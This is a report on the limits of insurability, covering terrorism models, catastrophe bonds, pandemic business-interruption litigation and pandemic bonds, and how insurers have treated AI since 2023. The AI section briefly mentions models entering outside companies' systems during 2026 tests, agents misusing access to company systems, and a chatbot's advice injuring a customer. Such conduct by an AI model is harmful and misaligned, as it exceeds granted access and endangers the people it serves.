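Terrorism models are much better at estimating damage than frequency. Engineers can calculate what a truck bomb would do to an office tower, but the chance that someone will use one depends on the attackers, who respond to defences. Modellers therefore need expert opinion. If a simulated bomb causes $2 billion of damage, and experts put the yearly chance between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200, the expected loss could be anywhere from $400,000 to $10 million a year.

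An insurer still benefits from the damage estimate. If it finds it has sold $3 billion of cover within a few streets of one tower, it can buy reinsurance or stop selling there. Simulation therefore helps more with the capacity limit than with the pricing limit. It can also make cover harder to find in crowded business districts, where insurers have the most reason to limit their exposure.

Collier argued that scholars should treat these methods as a coherent form of knowledge rather than dismiss them as subjective. The argument is fair for the damage estimates, which other engineers can check, but less convincing for the frequencies, on which two careful experts could differ widely. The sociologist Pat O'Malley has criticised the "crude binary" in which people can either calculate the future statistically or hardly calculate it at all, and a terrorism model falls between the two.

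Simulations also help people who cannot or do not want to insure against a disaster. Lakoff (2007) argued in *Preparing for the Next Emergency* that preparedness becomes especially important when threats reach the limits of insurance. Preparedness means using scenarios and exercises to plan for a disaster without relying on its probability. A hospital can use a bomb simulation to plan for 500 burns patients without knowing how likely the bomb is. As the anthropologist Courtney Canter explains, preparedness means assuming that the disaster will happen and trying to manage the consequences. Precaution, by contrast, aims to stop the disaster.

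### Catastrophe bonds

An insurer can use a simulation to estimate how much money it might need, but it still has to raise that money. Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, studied new ways of financing catastrophes, including catastrophe bonds. He saw them as a product of both the fear that catastrophes could not be insured and the extremes of capitalist ingenuity. The bonds might extend insurability because investors in the capital markets have far more money than insurers do.

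For example, an insurer that wants $200 million of hurricane cover can set up a separate company to sell three-year bonds worth that amount and keep the proceeds in safe assets. The insurer pays investors 6% a year, or $12 million, on top of what those assets earn. If a hurricane of a defined strength hits a defined stretch of coast, the insurer receives the $200 million and the investors lose it. Otherwise, the investors get their money back after three years.

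If such a hurricane has a 2% chance each year, the expected loss is $4 million, so the insurer pays three times that. But if its shareholders supplied the capital and wanted the 10% return assumed earlier in this report, the same protection would cost about $24 million a year. Bond investors can accept less because hurricanes seldom affect their other investments, and because each can invest a small part of what they own.

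These advantages are weaker for terrorism. Investors can't easily estimate the chance of an attack, and a large one would reduce the value of their other holdings. American share prices fell by more than a tenth in the first week of trading after 11 September. According to RMS, catastrophe bonds had added a little to the cover for hurricanes and earthquakes by 2005, but nobody had issued one for American terrorism risk. Britain's Pool Re issued a terrorism bond in 2019 that raised only £75 million, about 1% of the funds Pool Re already held.

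The bonds are therefore a good answer to Beck for some natural disasters but a poor one for terrorism, because they add substantial capital only when investors believe they can price the risk.

### Precaution in the war on terror

Insurers and the Treasury dealt with the cost of the next attack, while the police, the intelligence services and the armed forces tried to prevent it. The international relations scholars Aradau and van Munster argue that precaution connected many measures in the American and British "war on terror". They identify four ideas behind precaution: that no level of risk is acceptable, that governments should plan for the worst case, that suspects must show they are harmless, and that the damage would be serious and irreversible.

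Surveillance is one of Aradau and van Munster's main examples. Insurers and police forces had long sorted people into groups by risk, but this fails if a terrorist could belong to any group. The official British account of the London bombings of July 2005 described the four bombers as unexceptional. Aradau and van Munster argue that governments responded to this uncertainty by watching everyone, through measures such as identity cards and biometric checks.

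The detention of terrorism suspects shows how the burden of proof shifted. From 2001 Britain held foreign suspects without trial at Belmarsh prison in London. Aradau and van Munster cite a press report that the evidence against the detainees included a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. In their view, officials were making administrative decisions about what people might do, which courts are poorly suited to judge. In 2004 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, used the same reasoning to defend the invasion of Iraq. He admitted that intelligence was not hard fact, but asked whether people would prefer leaders "to act, even if it turns out to be wrong".

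Aradau and van Munster take from Ewald the two conditions for precaution: scientific uncertainty and the possibility of serious, irreversible damage. They also share his view that insurance is a way of governing and that decisions become political when knowledge runs out. They disagree with Beck that terrorism is uncontrollable by nature, and ask instead how governments came to describe it that way and what the description allowed governments to do.

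Aradau and van Munster depart from Ewald in applying precaution to people. His examples were products, medical treatments and environmental damage, and the law he studied made officials answerable to victims. In the war on terror, officials used precaution against suspects. Ewald had associated precaution with democratic debate, but Aradau and van Munster found the executive making decisions quickly. They also treat zero risk as essential to precaution, whereas Ewald's 2001 book and the French laws favoured proportionate measures. They see precaution as an addition to insurance, and count the transfer of catastrophe risk to capital markets among the new ways of governing uncertainty.

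Their interpretation fits Blair's speech and the British detentions well, but their selected examples cannot show how much precaution influenced each decision. They acknowledge that Blair had first presented the intelligence on Iraq as a firm basis for action. The American and British governments also had other reasons for the war. The courts had more influence than the account suggests. In December 2004 Britain's highest court ruled that the detentions violated human rights, and the next year Parliament replaced detention with restrictions on suspects outside prison.

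The British case also makes it unlikely that a lack of insurance led to these measures. Pool Re had offered terrorism cover with Treasury support since 1993, yet Britain still introduced detention without trial. Insurance could pay to rebuild an office, but voters and ministers wanted to prevent deaths. Precaution of this kind seems to follow from the compensation limit, which remains even when the property insurance market works.

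In *Precaution against Terrorism*, Stern judges the American strategy of pre-emption by its results. Under that strategy, hostile states had to show that they had no weapons of mass destruction or terrorist cells, or risk attack. Stern treats this as the precautionary principle applied to terrorism, and objects that acting on the worst case alone can create new dangers. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons, and the war killed far more people than the attacks of 2001. Stern proposes a review process for measures against terrorism, similar to the one the United States already had for precautionary rules on health and the environment.

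### Insurability as the work of institutions

By the 2010s many scholars of insurance had stopped looking for a fixed boundary between insurable and uninsurable risks. Lehtonen and Van Hoyweghen, in *Insurance and the Economization of Uncertainty*, summarised one study of medical underwriting as "Insurability is not given, it is made." They also described research by O'Malley and Alex Roberts on Australian fire insurance in the early twentieth century. Actuaries could begin their calculations only once certain forms of public and private government were in place, which suggests that the data that make a risk insurable may depend on institutions.

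In a later essay, *The ‘Becoming’ Insurable of Terrorism Risk in the US*, Bougen examined the congressional hearings that preceded the 2002 Act. Witnesses debated whether terrorism was impossible to calculate and too destructive for money to compensate, two obstacles close to this report's pricing and compensation limits. Supporters of federal help emphasised these obstacles, and opponents doubted they were insurmountable. One critic complained that the same people would call a federal fund for natural catastrophes a bailout. The supporters included insurers who wanted the help, so their testimony that terrorism was uninsurable was partly a negotiating position.

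Collier and colleagues develop the institutional view most fully in their work on climate change. They call insurance plastic because people can adapt it to very different political purposes. They also say that virtually all catastrophe insurance involves the state, as regulator, reinsurer or customer. If so, Beck's question about what private insurers would cover on their own concerns a market that hardly exists, and terrorism insurance is less of an exception than it seemed in 2002.

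The institutional view could become impossible to disprove if every state payment counts as insurance, because anything a government pays for would then be insurable. In *The New Orleans effect* (2023), the political scientist Colin Hay argued that environmental catastrophe would bring uninsurable risks that fall to the welfare state. Nick O'Donovan replied that Hay had used "uninsurable" in three different senses, one of which was that markets could not provide the cover. The institutional view is easier to test if insurance means a contract, with or without state support, at a price that the buyer will pay and that keeps the insurer solvent.

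Britain's experience suggests that the American gap in cover for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks owes more to the terms of the federal backstop than to the nature of the weapons. Insurers generally considered such attacks uninsurable because of the size, spread and persistence of the damage, according to an OECD study reported in Global Finance's *Terrorism Insurance / Holes in the Safety Net*. American insurers can still exclude them after more than twenty years of federal support, but that support still leaves insurers exposed to large losses. Under the current terms, an insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums and a $10 billion loss would have to pay $2.16 billion itself. In Britain, Pool Re has covered such attacks on commercial property since 2003, with a Treasury guarantee that has no ceiling.

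Farming provides better evidence against the institutional view, because it shows that institutions can create a product without making people want it at the price. In Africa, development agencies have promoted index insurance, which pays farmers when a measurement such as rainfall crosses a threshold, whether or not they have lost a crop. Collier and colleagues report that demand has stayed low and the contracts have remained inaccurate, even though agencies and insurers have redesigned them repeatedly.

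Climate change will provide a harder test. Insured losses from the disasters of 2017 reached a record $144 billion, against a ten-year average of $58 billion, and insurers have since withdrawn from some fire-prone areas of California and Australia. Rules that keep premiums below the cost of the risk may explain some of these withdrawals. If insurers stayed away even from places where regulators allowed full prices, towns had reduced the danger, and the state covered the largest losses, that would be strong evidence that the risk itself limits what can be insured.

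The view would also fail for a loss too large for the state to cover, or one that left nobody to claim.

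## Pandemic business-interruption losses from 2020

In March 2020 governments across much of the world ordered shops, restaurants and theatres to close to slow the spread of COVID-19. Many owners had business-interruption insurance and claimed on it, but most insurers refused to pay. Courts had to decide what the policies covered, and legislators had to decide whether insurers could bear such a loss. A pandemic, unlike a bomb or a reactor accident, can affect nearly every policyholder in a country within weeks.

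### Business-interruption cover and physical damage

Business-interruption insurance replaces income that a firm loses while it cannot operate. Suppose a fire closes a restaurant for six months. Property insurance pays to rebuild the kitchen. The restaurant normally takes in $100,000 a month, but while closed it saves $60,000 a month on food and hourly wages. Business-interruption insurance pays the other $40,000 a month towards rent, salaries and lost profit, for a total of $240,000.

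American firms usually buy business-interruption cover as an optional part of their property insurance. In *Examining Frameworks to Address Future Pandemic Risk*, the economist Hartwig (2021) told a Senate subcommittee that this cover pays only if direct physical loss of or damage to property causes the interruption. This condition keeps most claims local and gives the insurer something to inspect. It also limits how long a claim lasts, because payments normally stop once the owner has had time to make repairs. Without the condition, an insurer could owe money whenever customers stayed away.

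British insurers had often sold extensions that did not require physical damage. Some covered losses after a case of a notifiable disease near the premises, and others covered closure by a public authority. Insurers had priced these extensions for local outbreaks, such as food poisoning at a hotel.

### The virus exclusions of 2006

Most American policies also excluded losses caused by viruses. In July 2006 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, had asked state regulators to approve an exclusion for loss caused by any virus, bacterium or other microorganism that can make people ill. The exclusion applied to lost business income and closures by public authorities as well as property damage.

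The office's main concern was that a future pandemic might lead policyholders to seek cover that insurers had never intended to give, according to its own explanation, *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006). The exclusion is often traced to SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, but the explanation lists SARS as just one example, along with avian flu, legionella and anthrax. A smaller drafting body filed a similar exclusion in autumn 2006 with an avian flu pandemic in mind (Insurance Journal, 2006).

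Podoshen wrote that property policies had not paid out for contamination by disease. Campbell (2025), in *Companion Case Briefs*, cites two lawyers for policyholders who disagree and say that the industry had paid millions of dollars for interruptions due to SARS. If they are right, the exclusion removed cover that some insurers had honoured. By March 2020, the exclusion or a similar one was in nearly 83% of American business-interruption policies.

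### The loss and the money available

The best-known estimate of the losses came from the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group whose members write nearly 60% of the market. It estimated that small firms were losing $255 billion to $431 billion a month, and that insurers' total surplus, their capital above what they expect to owe, was about $800 billion. The association used these figures to oppose state and city bills that would have made insurers pay regardless of what their policies said.

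The larger figure includes firms with no business-interruption cover, according to the association's testimony in *Federal Response to the Economic Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Baldwin and Cooper, 2020). A Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2020) misread it as the cost of paying all small firms with such cover. For insured small firms, the association estimated $52 billion to $223 billion a month. The table divides the surplus by each estimate. The last row assumes that the 17% of policies without a virus exclusion accounted for 17% of insured losses.

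| Losses counted | Loss per month | How long $800 billion would last |
|---|---|---|
| Firms of every size, insured or not | $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion | 22 to 24 days |
| Firms with fewer than 100 employees, insured or not | $255 billion to $431 billion | 1.9 to 3.1 months |
| The same, with business-interruption cover only | $52 billion to $223 billion | 3.6 to 15 months |
| The same, with cover and no virus exclusion | $9 billion to $38 billion | 21 to 90 months |

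The surplus figure is plausible, since a comparison in Hartwig's testimony implies a surplus of about $900 billion a year later. But the surplus also backs every home and car policy in the country, so insurers could not have spent it all on business-interruption claims. AM Best's *Two Months of Retroactive Business Interruption Coverage Could Wipe Out Half* estimates that only $633 billion of it belonged to companies exposed to these claims.

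The loss figures are less reliable. They depend on the assumption that the pandemic would affect 60% to 90% of small firms, and Reuters found lower estimates. Lawrence Powell, an insurance professor, put the maximum for insured firms at $120 billion a month. Tyler Leverty, another insurance professor, said the cost for firms without a pandemic exclusion would be "in the millions per month". This last figure, which Campbell repeats as evidence that the industry inflated the threat, looks much too low. Even if only 40% of small firms had cover and 83% of their policies excluded viruses, the association's range would still be $17 billion to $29 billion a month.

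The bills that would have overridden exclusions could have ruined insurers within months or a little over a year, depending on the estimate. Paying only the policies without an exclusion would have been very expensive but probably survivable. New Jersey's bill stalled, and the council in Washington, D.C., shelved a similar plan after members said they feared insolvency and a long court fight.

### FCA v Arch

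In June 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how insurers in Britain treat their customers, brought a test case on behalf of policyholders. It involved eight insurers and 21 sample policies. The UK Supreme Court decided the case largely in the policyholders' favour in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021).

A typical disease clause covered losses that followed a case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the premises. Courts usually ask whether a loss would have happened but for the insured event, and the insurers argued that these losses would have happened without the local cases. If nobody within 25 miles of a pub in Devon had caught the virus, the government would still have closed every pub in England because of cases elsewhere. On this reasoning, no local outbreak caused any closure, even though the government closed the pubs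 because of all the outbreaks together.

The court agreed with the insurers that the clause covered only the effects of cases inside the radius, but it rejected the but-for test (Pointon, Thompson and Soar, 2021, *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others*). The judges imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody had caused the fall. Ministers had acted on the known cases as a whole, so each case was an equally effective cause of the closures, and one case within the radius before the order was enough to establish causation.

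The insurers also relied on trends clauses, which adjust a payment to reflect what the business would have earned if the insured event had not happened. The court ruled that insurers could not use these clauses to reduce payments because of the wider pandemic, since the pandemic had the same underlying cause as the insured event. To reach this result, it overruled a 2010 decision about a hotel in New Orleans. Hurricanes had damaged both the hotel and the city in 2005, and the hotel's insurer had paid less, arguing that guests would have stayed away from the damaged city even if the hotel had been intact. Two of the Supreme Court judges had helped decide the hotel case and now concluded that they had been wrong.

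By March 2023 insurers had paid £1.41 billion in final settlements to 36,904 policyholders, an average of about £38,000 each, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). They had also made interim payments of £295 million on 1,074 unsettled claims, for a total of about £1.7 billion. The true total is higher because the FCA left out contracts for large risks, and the FCA has published no figures since. British insurers therefore survived covering some pandemic losses that they had not meant to insure.

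### The American cases

Few American firms had disease extensions, so most had to argue that a closure order, or virus particles in the building, amounted to direct physical loss of property. By the end of February 2022, the University of Pennsylvania's Covid Coverage Litigation Tracker had listed about 2,227 of their lawsuits, of which 1,974 involved business interruption, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *COVID-19 Coverage Litigation*. The true number is higher, because state courts have no common electronic record.

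Insurers won most of the rulings. Claims Journal (2022) reported that insurers had won more than 95% of 598 federal rulings on motions to dismiss, which ask a judge to end a case before trial, and more than 78% of 194 state rulings. They had also won about 52 summary judgments outright and 10 in part, while policyholders had won 11.

The virus exclusion seemed decisive in early rulings. According to an October 2020 count on the tracker's blog, policyholders had survived 9 of 16 motions to dismiss when their policies had no virus exclusion, but only 5 of 29 when the policies had one. The exclusion mattered less once appeal courts agreed that physical loss required some tangible change to the property.

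By March 2025 the tracker listed 1,199 trial-court rulings. Farella Braun + Martel's *Texas Case Shows Why Juries Are Well-Suited To COVID Suits*, an article sympathetic to policyholders, says that only one produced a judgment for a policyholder. That count must leave out some of the earlier summary judgments. In the one case it counts, a Houston jury found in 2022 that the virus had caused Baylor College of Medicine nearly $50 million in losses, but a Texas appeals court overturned the verdict in January 2025.

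North Carolina's Supreme Court took a different view in December 2024, ruling for sixteen restaurants and bars whose policies had no virus exclusion. The court reasoned that because the policies mentioned "loss" separately from "damage", a policyholder could reasonably think that losing the use of a dining room counted as a loss. Under a long-standing rule, courts read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. On the same day, the court rejected a claim by Cato, a clothing chain, because its policy excluded contamination by viruses.

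Campbell counted only Vermont on North Carolina's side, while twelve states had ruled for insurers and seven had sent cases back without deciding. The National Law Review's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025) describes North Carolina as the insurers' only defeat in a state supreme court, probably because Vermont's court had only allowed a shipbuilder's claim to continue. The article predicts little effect on the industry, since the time limits for new claims in North Carolina have passed.

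The two countries differed mainly because their insurers had promised different things in their policies. This is weak evidence on whether pandemics are insurable, because British insurers had not intended to cover a pandemic and American insurers had mostly tried to exclude it.

### Whether private insurers could cover a pandemic

The Geneva Association concluded in 2021 that private insurers had never been able, and had never intended, to cover business losses from pandemics in general. It had estimated in a 2020 report that the world's insurers would need to collect business-interruption premiums for 150 years to pay for the output lost in 2020. Hartwig, Greg Niehaus and Joseph Qiu found in a 2020 article that insurers had offered very few products covering economic losses from pandemics.

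Their first argument is that pandemic losses are correlated. A pandemic interrupts business everywhere for months, so few policyholders are left unaffected to pay for the others. It also lowers the value of the investments that insurers hold in reserve. Baldwin and Cooper put the industry's loss from falling markets at $87 billion by May 2020, before any payment for business interruption.

Three months of losses for all small firms, at the lowest estimate of $255 billion a month, come to $765 billion. If a pandemic on that scale happened once in fifty years, the expected loss would be about $15 billion a year. But investors who wanted the 10% return assumed earlier in this report would charge about $76 billion a year to put up the $765 billion. American firms pay only about $54 billion a year for all their commercial property insurance, so the main obstacle is the capacity limit.

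Hartwig argued in the Senate that pandemic losses are also deliberate, because governments choose to close businesses and customers choose to stay at home, whereas insurers cover accidents. This argument is weaker than the one from correlation. Insurers worry about deliberate losses mainly because the policyholder might cause them, and a restaurant owner can't order a national lockdown. Many property policies already cover closure by a public authority after damage nearby. A government might close businesses more readily if it knew that insurers would pay, but that is a reason to limit the cover or charge more for it.

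Government orders may also explain less of the loss than the argument suggests. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared American businesses across boundaries where the rules differed. Consumer visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. Most people stayed away because they feared infection, and that fear, like fear of a flood, isn't deliberate.

Some private policies did pay. After SARS, the All England Club began insuring the Wimbledon tennis championships against cancellation because of a pandemic. The press reported a premium of about £1.5 million a year and a payout of about £114 million for 2020. At that rate, the club would have paid about £25 million in premiums over 17 years. If the premium had reflected only the expected loss, it would have implied a cancellation about once in 76 years, a reasonable guess given the influenza pandemics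 of the twentieth century.

Wimbledon's policy shows that insurers can price pandemic risk, but it is little evidence that they can cover it on a large scale. The insurers could pay because few other events had bought the same cover, and £114 million was small compared with their capital. If every British firm had bought a similar policy, all would have claimed in the same spring. Insurers can therefore cover pandemic losses for a small share of firms, but not for most of them. A faulty AI model used by thousands of companies might also lead them all to claim at once.

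Demand was weak too. Baldwin and Cooper said that a few insurers had offered limited cover for viruses before 2020 but that very few firms bought it. They attributed this to the price. Owners may also have underestimated the danger, or expected the government to help.

### Why the American backstop failed

In 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney proposed a Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, modelled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers that joined would have covered business interruption from future pandemics, paying at most about $50 billion a year between them. The government would have paid most of the rest, up to a total of $750 billion. By the trade body's estimates, that total would have covered small firms for two or three months, or firms of every size for about three weeks.

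The insurers' association opposed the plan. Baldwin and Cooper argued that most insurers would decline to take part, because taking part would require them to offer pandemic cover on all their business-interruption policies. The draft they discussed also required insurers to buy federal reinsurance at a price that reflected the risk, which would have made the policies too expensive for most customers.

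The insurers preferred a Business Continuity Protection Program, under which they would have sold and administered the cover but borne none of the losses. A firm that bought it would have received up to 80% of three months' revenue, calculated by formula. Hartwig pointed out that a firm could therefore collect even if its revenue had risen. The closures had also lasted much longer than three months in many places.

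Congress passed neither plan, partly because insurers needed help less than they had in 2002, when regulators in some states would not let them exclude terrorism. In 2020 most of their policies already excluded viruses and courts were enforcing those exclusions, so a backstop would have exposed insurers to a risk they had avoided.

Congress approved more than $5.7 trillion of pandemic relief within a year, and Hartwig used this to argue that no insurance programme was needed. But each rescue makes a voluntary programme harder to start, since firms have less reason to pay premiums if they expect free aid.

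### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of catastrophe bonds to pay for emergency responses to epidemics in the poorest countries, and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors in the riskier bonds earned about 11 percentage points above the market interest rate.

The bonds could pay out for a coronavirus only after the outbreak had lasted twelve weeks and killed at least 250 people in eligible countries, including at least 20 in a second country, and only if cases were still rising. COVID-19 met these conditions at the end of March 2020, and the firm that checked them confirmed this on 17 April, eleven weeks after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency. The bonds and related contracts then provided about $196 million for 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each.

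The delay was deliberate, because strict conditions protect investors from paying for outbreaks that soon end, and so reduce the interest they demand. But money is most useful early in an epidemic, when tests and isolation can still contain it. The conditions also prevented any payment from the bonds for an Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, because very few people died in other countries. The World Bank abandoned plans for a second issue and closed the facility in 2021.

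### How states compensated firms

Most of the money for closed businesses came directly from governments. The American Paycheck Protection Program lent firms about $800 billion, nearly equal to the insurers' surplus, and forgave most of the loans. Britain spent about £70 billion paying up to 80% of the wages of employees whose work had stopped, roughly forty times what insurers had paid under the policies in the FCA's figures. Germany's aid most resembled business-interruption insurance. For November and December 2020, firms that the government had ordered to close could receive up to 75% of their revenue from the same months of 2019.

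Governments could start paying quickly because firms did not have to prove damage or causation, but much of the money went to firms that did not need it. David Autor and colleagues (2022) estimated that only 23% to 34% of the Paycheck Protection Program money supported jobs that would otherwise have disappeared. An insurance scheme with records of each firm's income and costs might have targeted payments more accurately, though it would have been slower.

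The case for paying also differs from the usual case for insurance. Barry (2022), in *Epidemic and Insurance*, distinguishes the solidarity of insurance, where the group protects each member by sharing losses and membership gives people rights, from that of an epidemic, where members may infect one another and owe each other duties such as keeping apart. Barry thinks people confused the two during the pandemic, and suggests this is one reason few adopted contact-tracing apps.

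The owner of a closed restaurant had a duty to shut so that customers would not infect one another, and then claimed a right to compensation. An insurance pool is a poor source of that compensation when nearly all its members are closed too. Taxpayers are a better source, partly because so many of them benefited from the closure. In Ewald's terms, states applied precaution to the virus, whose death rate was still uncertain and which caused deaths that money could not make good. They applied solidarity to the firms that bore the cost of closing, whose lost income money could replace.

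No large economy appears to have created a permanent insurance scheme for pandemic closures by late 2026. France considered a compulsory one in 2020 but dropped it when business groups objected to another charge. Britain reinsured cover for live events cancelled by government restrictions, but only for a year from September 2021. Some permanent wage schemes, such as Germany's short-time work benefit, would operate in another pandemic, but they do not replace a firm's lost profit. The Pandemic Fund, set up in 2022 and hosted by the World Bank, makes preparedness grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers, but does not insure countries against the cost of an outbreak.

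## How insurers have treated AI since 2023

American insurers have begun to exclude AI while most of the losses it causes are still small or moderate, much as they put virus exclusions into most business-interruption policies years before COVID-19. The claims and lawsuits since 2023 have mainly concerned copyright, defamation, discrimination, fraud and bad advice. These losses can be expensive for one company, but none has come close to straining a national insurance market. Nearly all the evidence on how insurers treat AI comes from such losses, and only part of it applies to a catastrophe.

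### Silent cover

A policy gives silent cover when its wording neither names a risk nor excludes it. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure the customer. The shop's general liability policy covers injuries the business causes to other people. The policy doesn't mention chatbots, so the insurer would probably have to pay, even though it never asked about the chatbot when it set the premium. American insurers covered terrorism in much the same way before 2001.

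CSIS reports that lawyers and insurers generally read existing business policies as covering AI. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model, underwrite or price the risk. In July the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, was silent cover that nobody had priced. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so a high estimate helps its business. But a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market supports the general point, finding that insurers collected little information on how their customers used AI and that most answers rested on opinion rather than data.

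*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers for the Geneva Association. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms believed their policies already covered generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content. The COVID-19 lawsuits showed how expensive it can be when insurers and customers read the same wording differently.

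Insurers became more concerned as lawsuits increased. Testudo Global, which sells AI insurance, counted a 978% rise in the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is large partly because there were very few such lawsuits in 2021. Wolfe Research put consumer lawsuits over AI against American businesses at about 800 in 2025, up 140% in a year. Insurance claims seem to have grown more slowly. In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

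### The exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office, which drafted the virus exclusion of 2006, wrote three standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the coverage each one removes.

| Clause | Cover it changes | Losses from generative AI that it removes |
|---|---|---|
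| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. If the hardware shop's insurer added CG 40 47 to the policy, it would not have to pay for the injuries from the fumes. If it added only CG 40 48, it would still have to pay for those injuries, but it would not have to pay a claim that the chatbot defamed a competitor.

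Some insurers have drafted much broader clauses. W. R. Berkley proposed one that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including any product or service that incorporates it. If an accountant makes a mistake by hand and the client's lawsuit wrongly blames AI software, the insurer could refuse the claim because of the allegation alone. The accountant might then have to pay for a legal defence as well as any damages.

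The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had granted more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed such requests, though not all have used the exclusions. AIG, for example, filed an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it.

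These figures count requests, so they don't show how many businesses have lost cover. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer whom Jergler interviewed, expects insurers to start using the clauses soon, but said it would take a round of renewals to learn how widely they are used. The virus exclusion also began as an optional clause before it became common.

#### AI agents

The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. Some existing policies may already fail to cover damage caused by agents. For example, a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover an agent that misuses its access to the insured company's systems.

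Insurers price most cyber coverage on the assumption that sophisticated attacks are expensive to run. Models from several developers undermined that assumption in 2026 when they entered outside companies' systems during tests. If attacks become cheap, criminals can profit from small firms that were once not worth the effort, and premiums based on past attacks will be too low. Defenders also have less time to fix software flaws. Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack had fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. It added that underwriters cannot properly assess the most capable models, because developers restrict access to them and the public tests have become too easy.

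#### Objections to broad exclusions

Brokers have opposed the broadest exclusions. Doyle warned that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, said that where AI adds to an existing danger, insurers would find it impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Phillips makes a similar point about cyber insurance, where an insurer could contest a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause.

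The brokers' objection is strong, even though they earn their living from policies that customers want to buy. If a hospital uses AI in its scheduling, billing and telephone systems, a clause that excludes any involvement of AI could affect most of the hospital's claims, including many that it would have made without AI. The exclusion would also broaden each year as software companies added AI to their products, even if its wording stayed the same.

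### The Geneva Association's rating

In October 2025 the Geneva Association published its rating of generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria of insurability. According to Jia and colleagues, the three most serious problems were maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS lists the same three in its main discussion but elsewhere replaces average loss with loss frequency. The Geneva Association was less concerned about frequency because it expected AI losses to become common enough in the medium term to estimate.

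Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a large scale, which raises the maximum possible loss. Regulatory fines and misinformation could make the average loss high. Information asymmetry arises because an insurer can't easily check which AI systems a customer uses or how carefully. The customer may also switch to a different version of a model soon after the insurer examines it.

The first two problems relate mainly to the capacity limit, and information asymmetry relates mainly to the pricing limit. The rating does not cover the compensation limit. Jia and colleagues considered only risks to businesses, not wider harms to society, so the rating explains why an insurer might hesitate to cover a bank's chatbot but does not assess an AI catastrophe. Older kinds of AI, which sort data or make predictions within a narrow task, were rated relatively well.

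CSIS argues that generative AI has no stable average loss because the same kind of failure, a system confidently producing false content, has cost anywhere from 812 Canadian dollars to $1.5 billion. But its examples are different kinds of loss. Air Canada paid the smallest sum after its chatbot misinformed a customer. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who impersonated its executives with AI-generated video. Google faced a $110 million defamation claim, which is a demand rather than a loss. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, which had nothing to do with false content. Insurers would normally treat these as separate risks under separate kinds of policy. The range shows that "AI losses" is too broad a category to price, but insurers might still be able to price a narrower risk such as bad advice from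 airline chatbots.

#### What buyers say they would pay

In February 2025 the Geneva Association surveyed 100 buyers in each of six large insurance markets: the United States, China, Japan, Britain, Germany and France. More than 90% said they needed insurance for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Cyber risks were the most common concern.

Jia and colleagues called this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advised caution. The survey included only people whose firms already used generative AI and had recently bought insurance, and their answers didn't commit them to paying more. The extra money might not buy much coverage. A firm that now pays $100,000 a year would add $10,000, which would cover the expected cost of a $5 million loss only if such a loss happened no more than once in 500 years, before the insurer added anything for expenses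 or capital.

Demand was highest among firms that used generative AI often or had already suffered a severe failure, which is a warning sign of adverse selection.

### One model, thousands of policyholders

If a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Spain use the same AI model, one defect could cause losses at both, whereas a fire at one doesn't make a fire at the other more likely. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said in November 2025 that insurers could not afford an AI provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

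The insurer from the start of this report has 10,000 policies and expects $100 million of claims a year. If 4,000 of its policyholders used the same model, and a faulty update cost a quarter of them $1 million each, the insurer would owe $1 billion, or ten years' worth of expected claims. Reinsurance would help less than usual, because other insurers would be passing on losses from the same update.

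Terrorism insurers can at least limit how much coverage they sell near one tower, because they know where the buildings are. AI insurers often don't know which model each customer uses. The customer may not know either if its chatbot supplier chose the model.

Most defects would not affect every customer, because companies use models for different tasks and with different amounts of human checking. A provider may also be able to withdraw a faulty update. But even a weak correlation between losses can cause an insurer trouble, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

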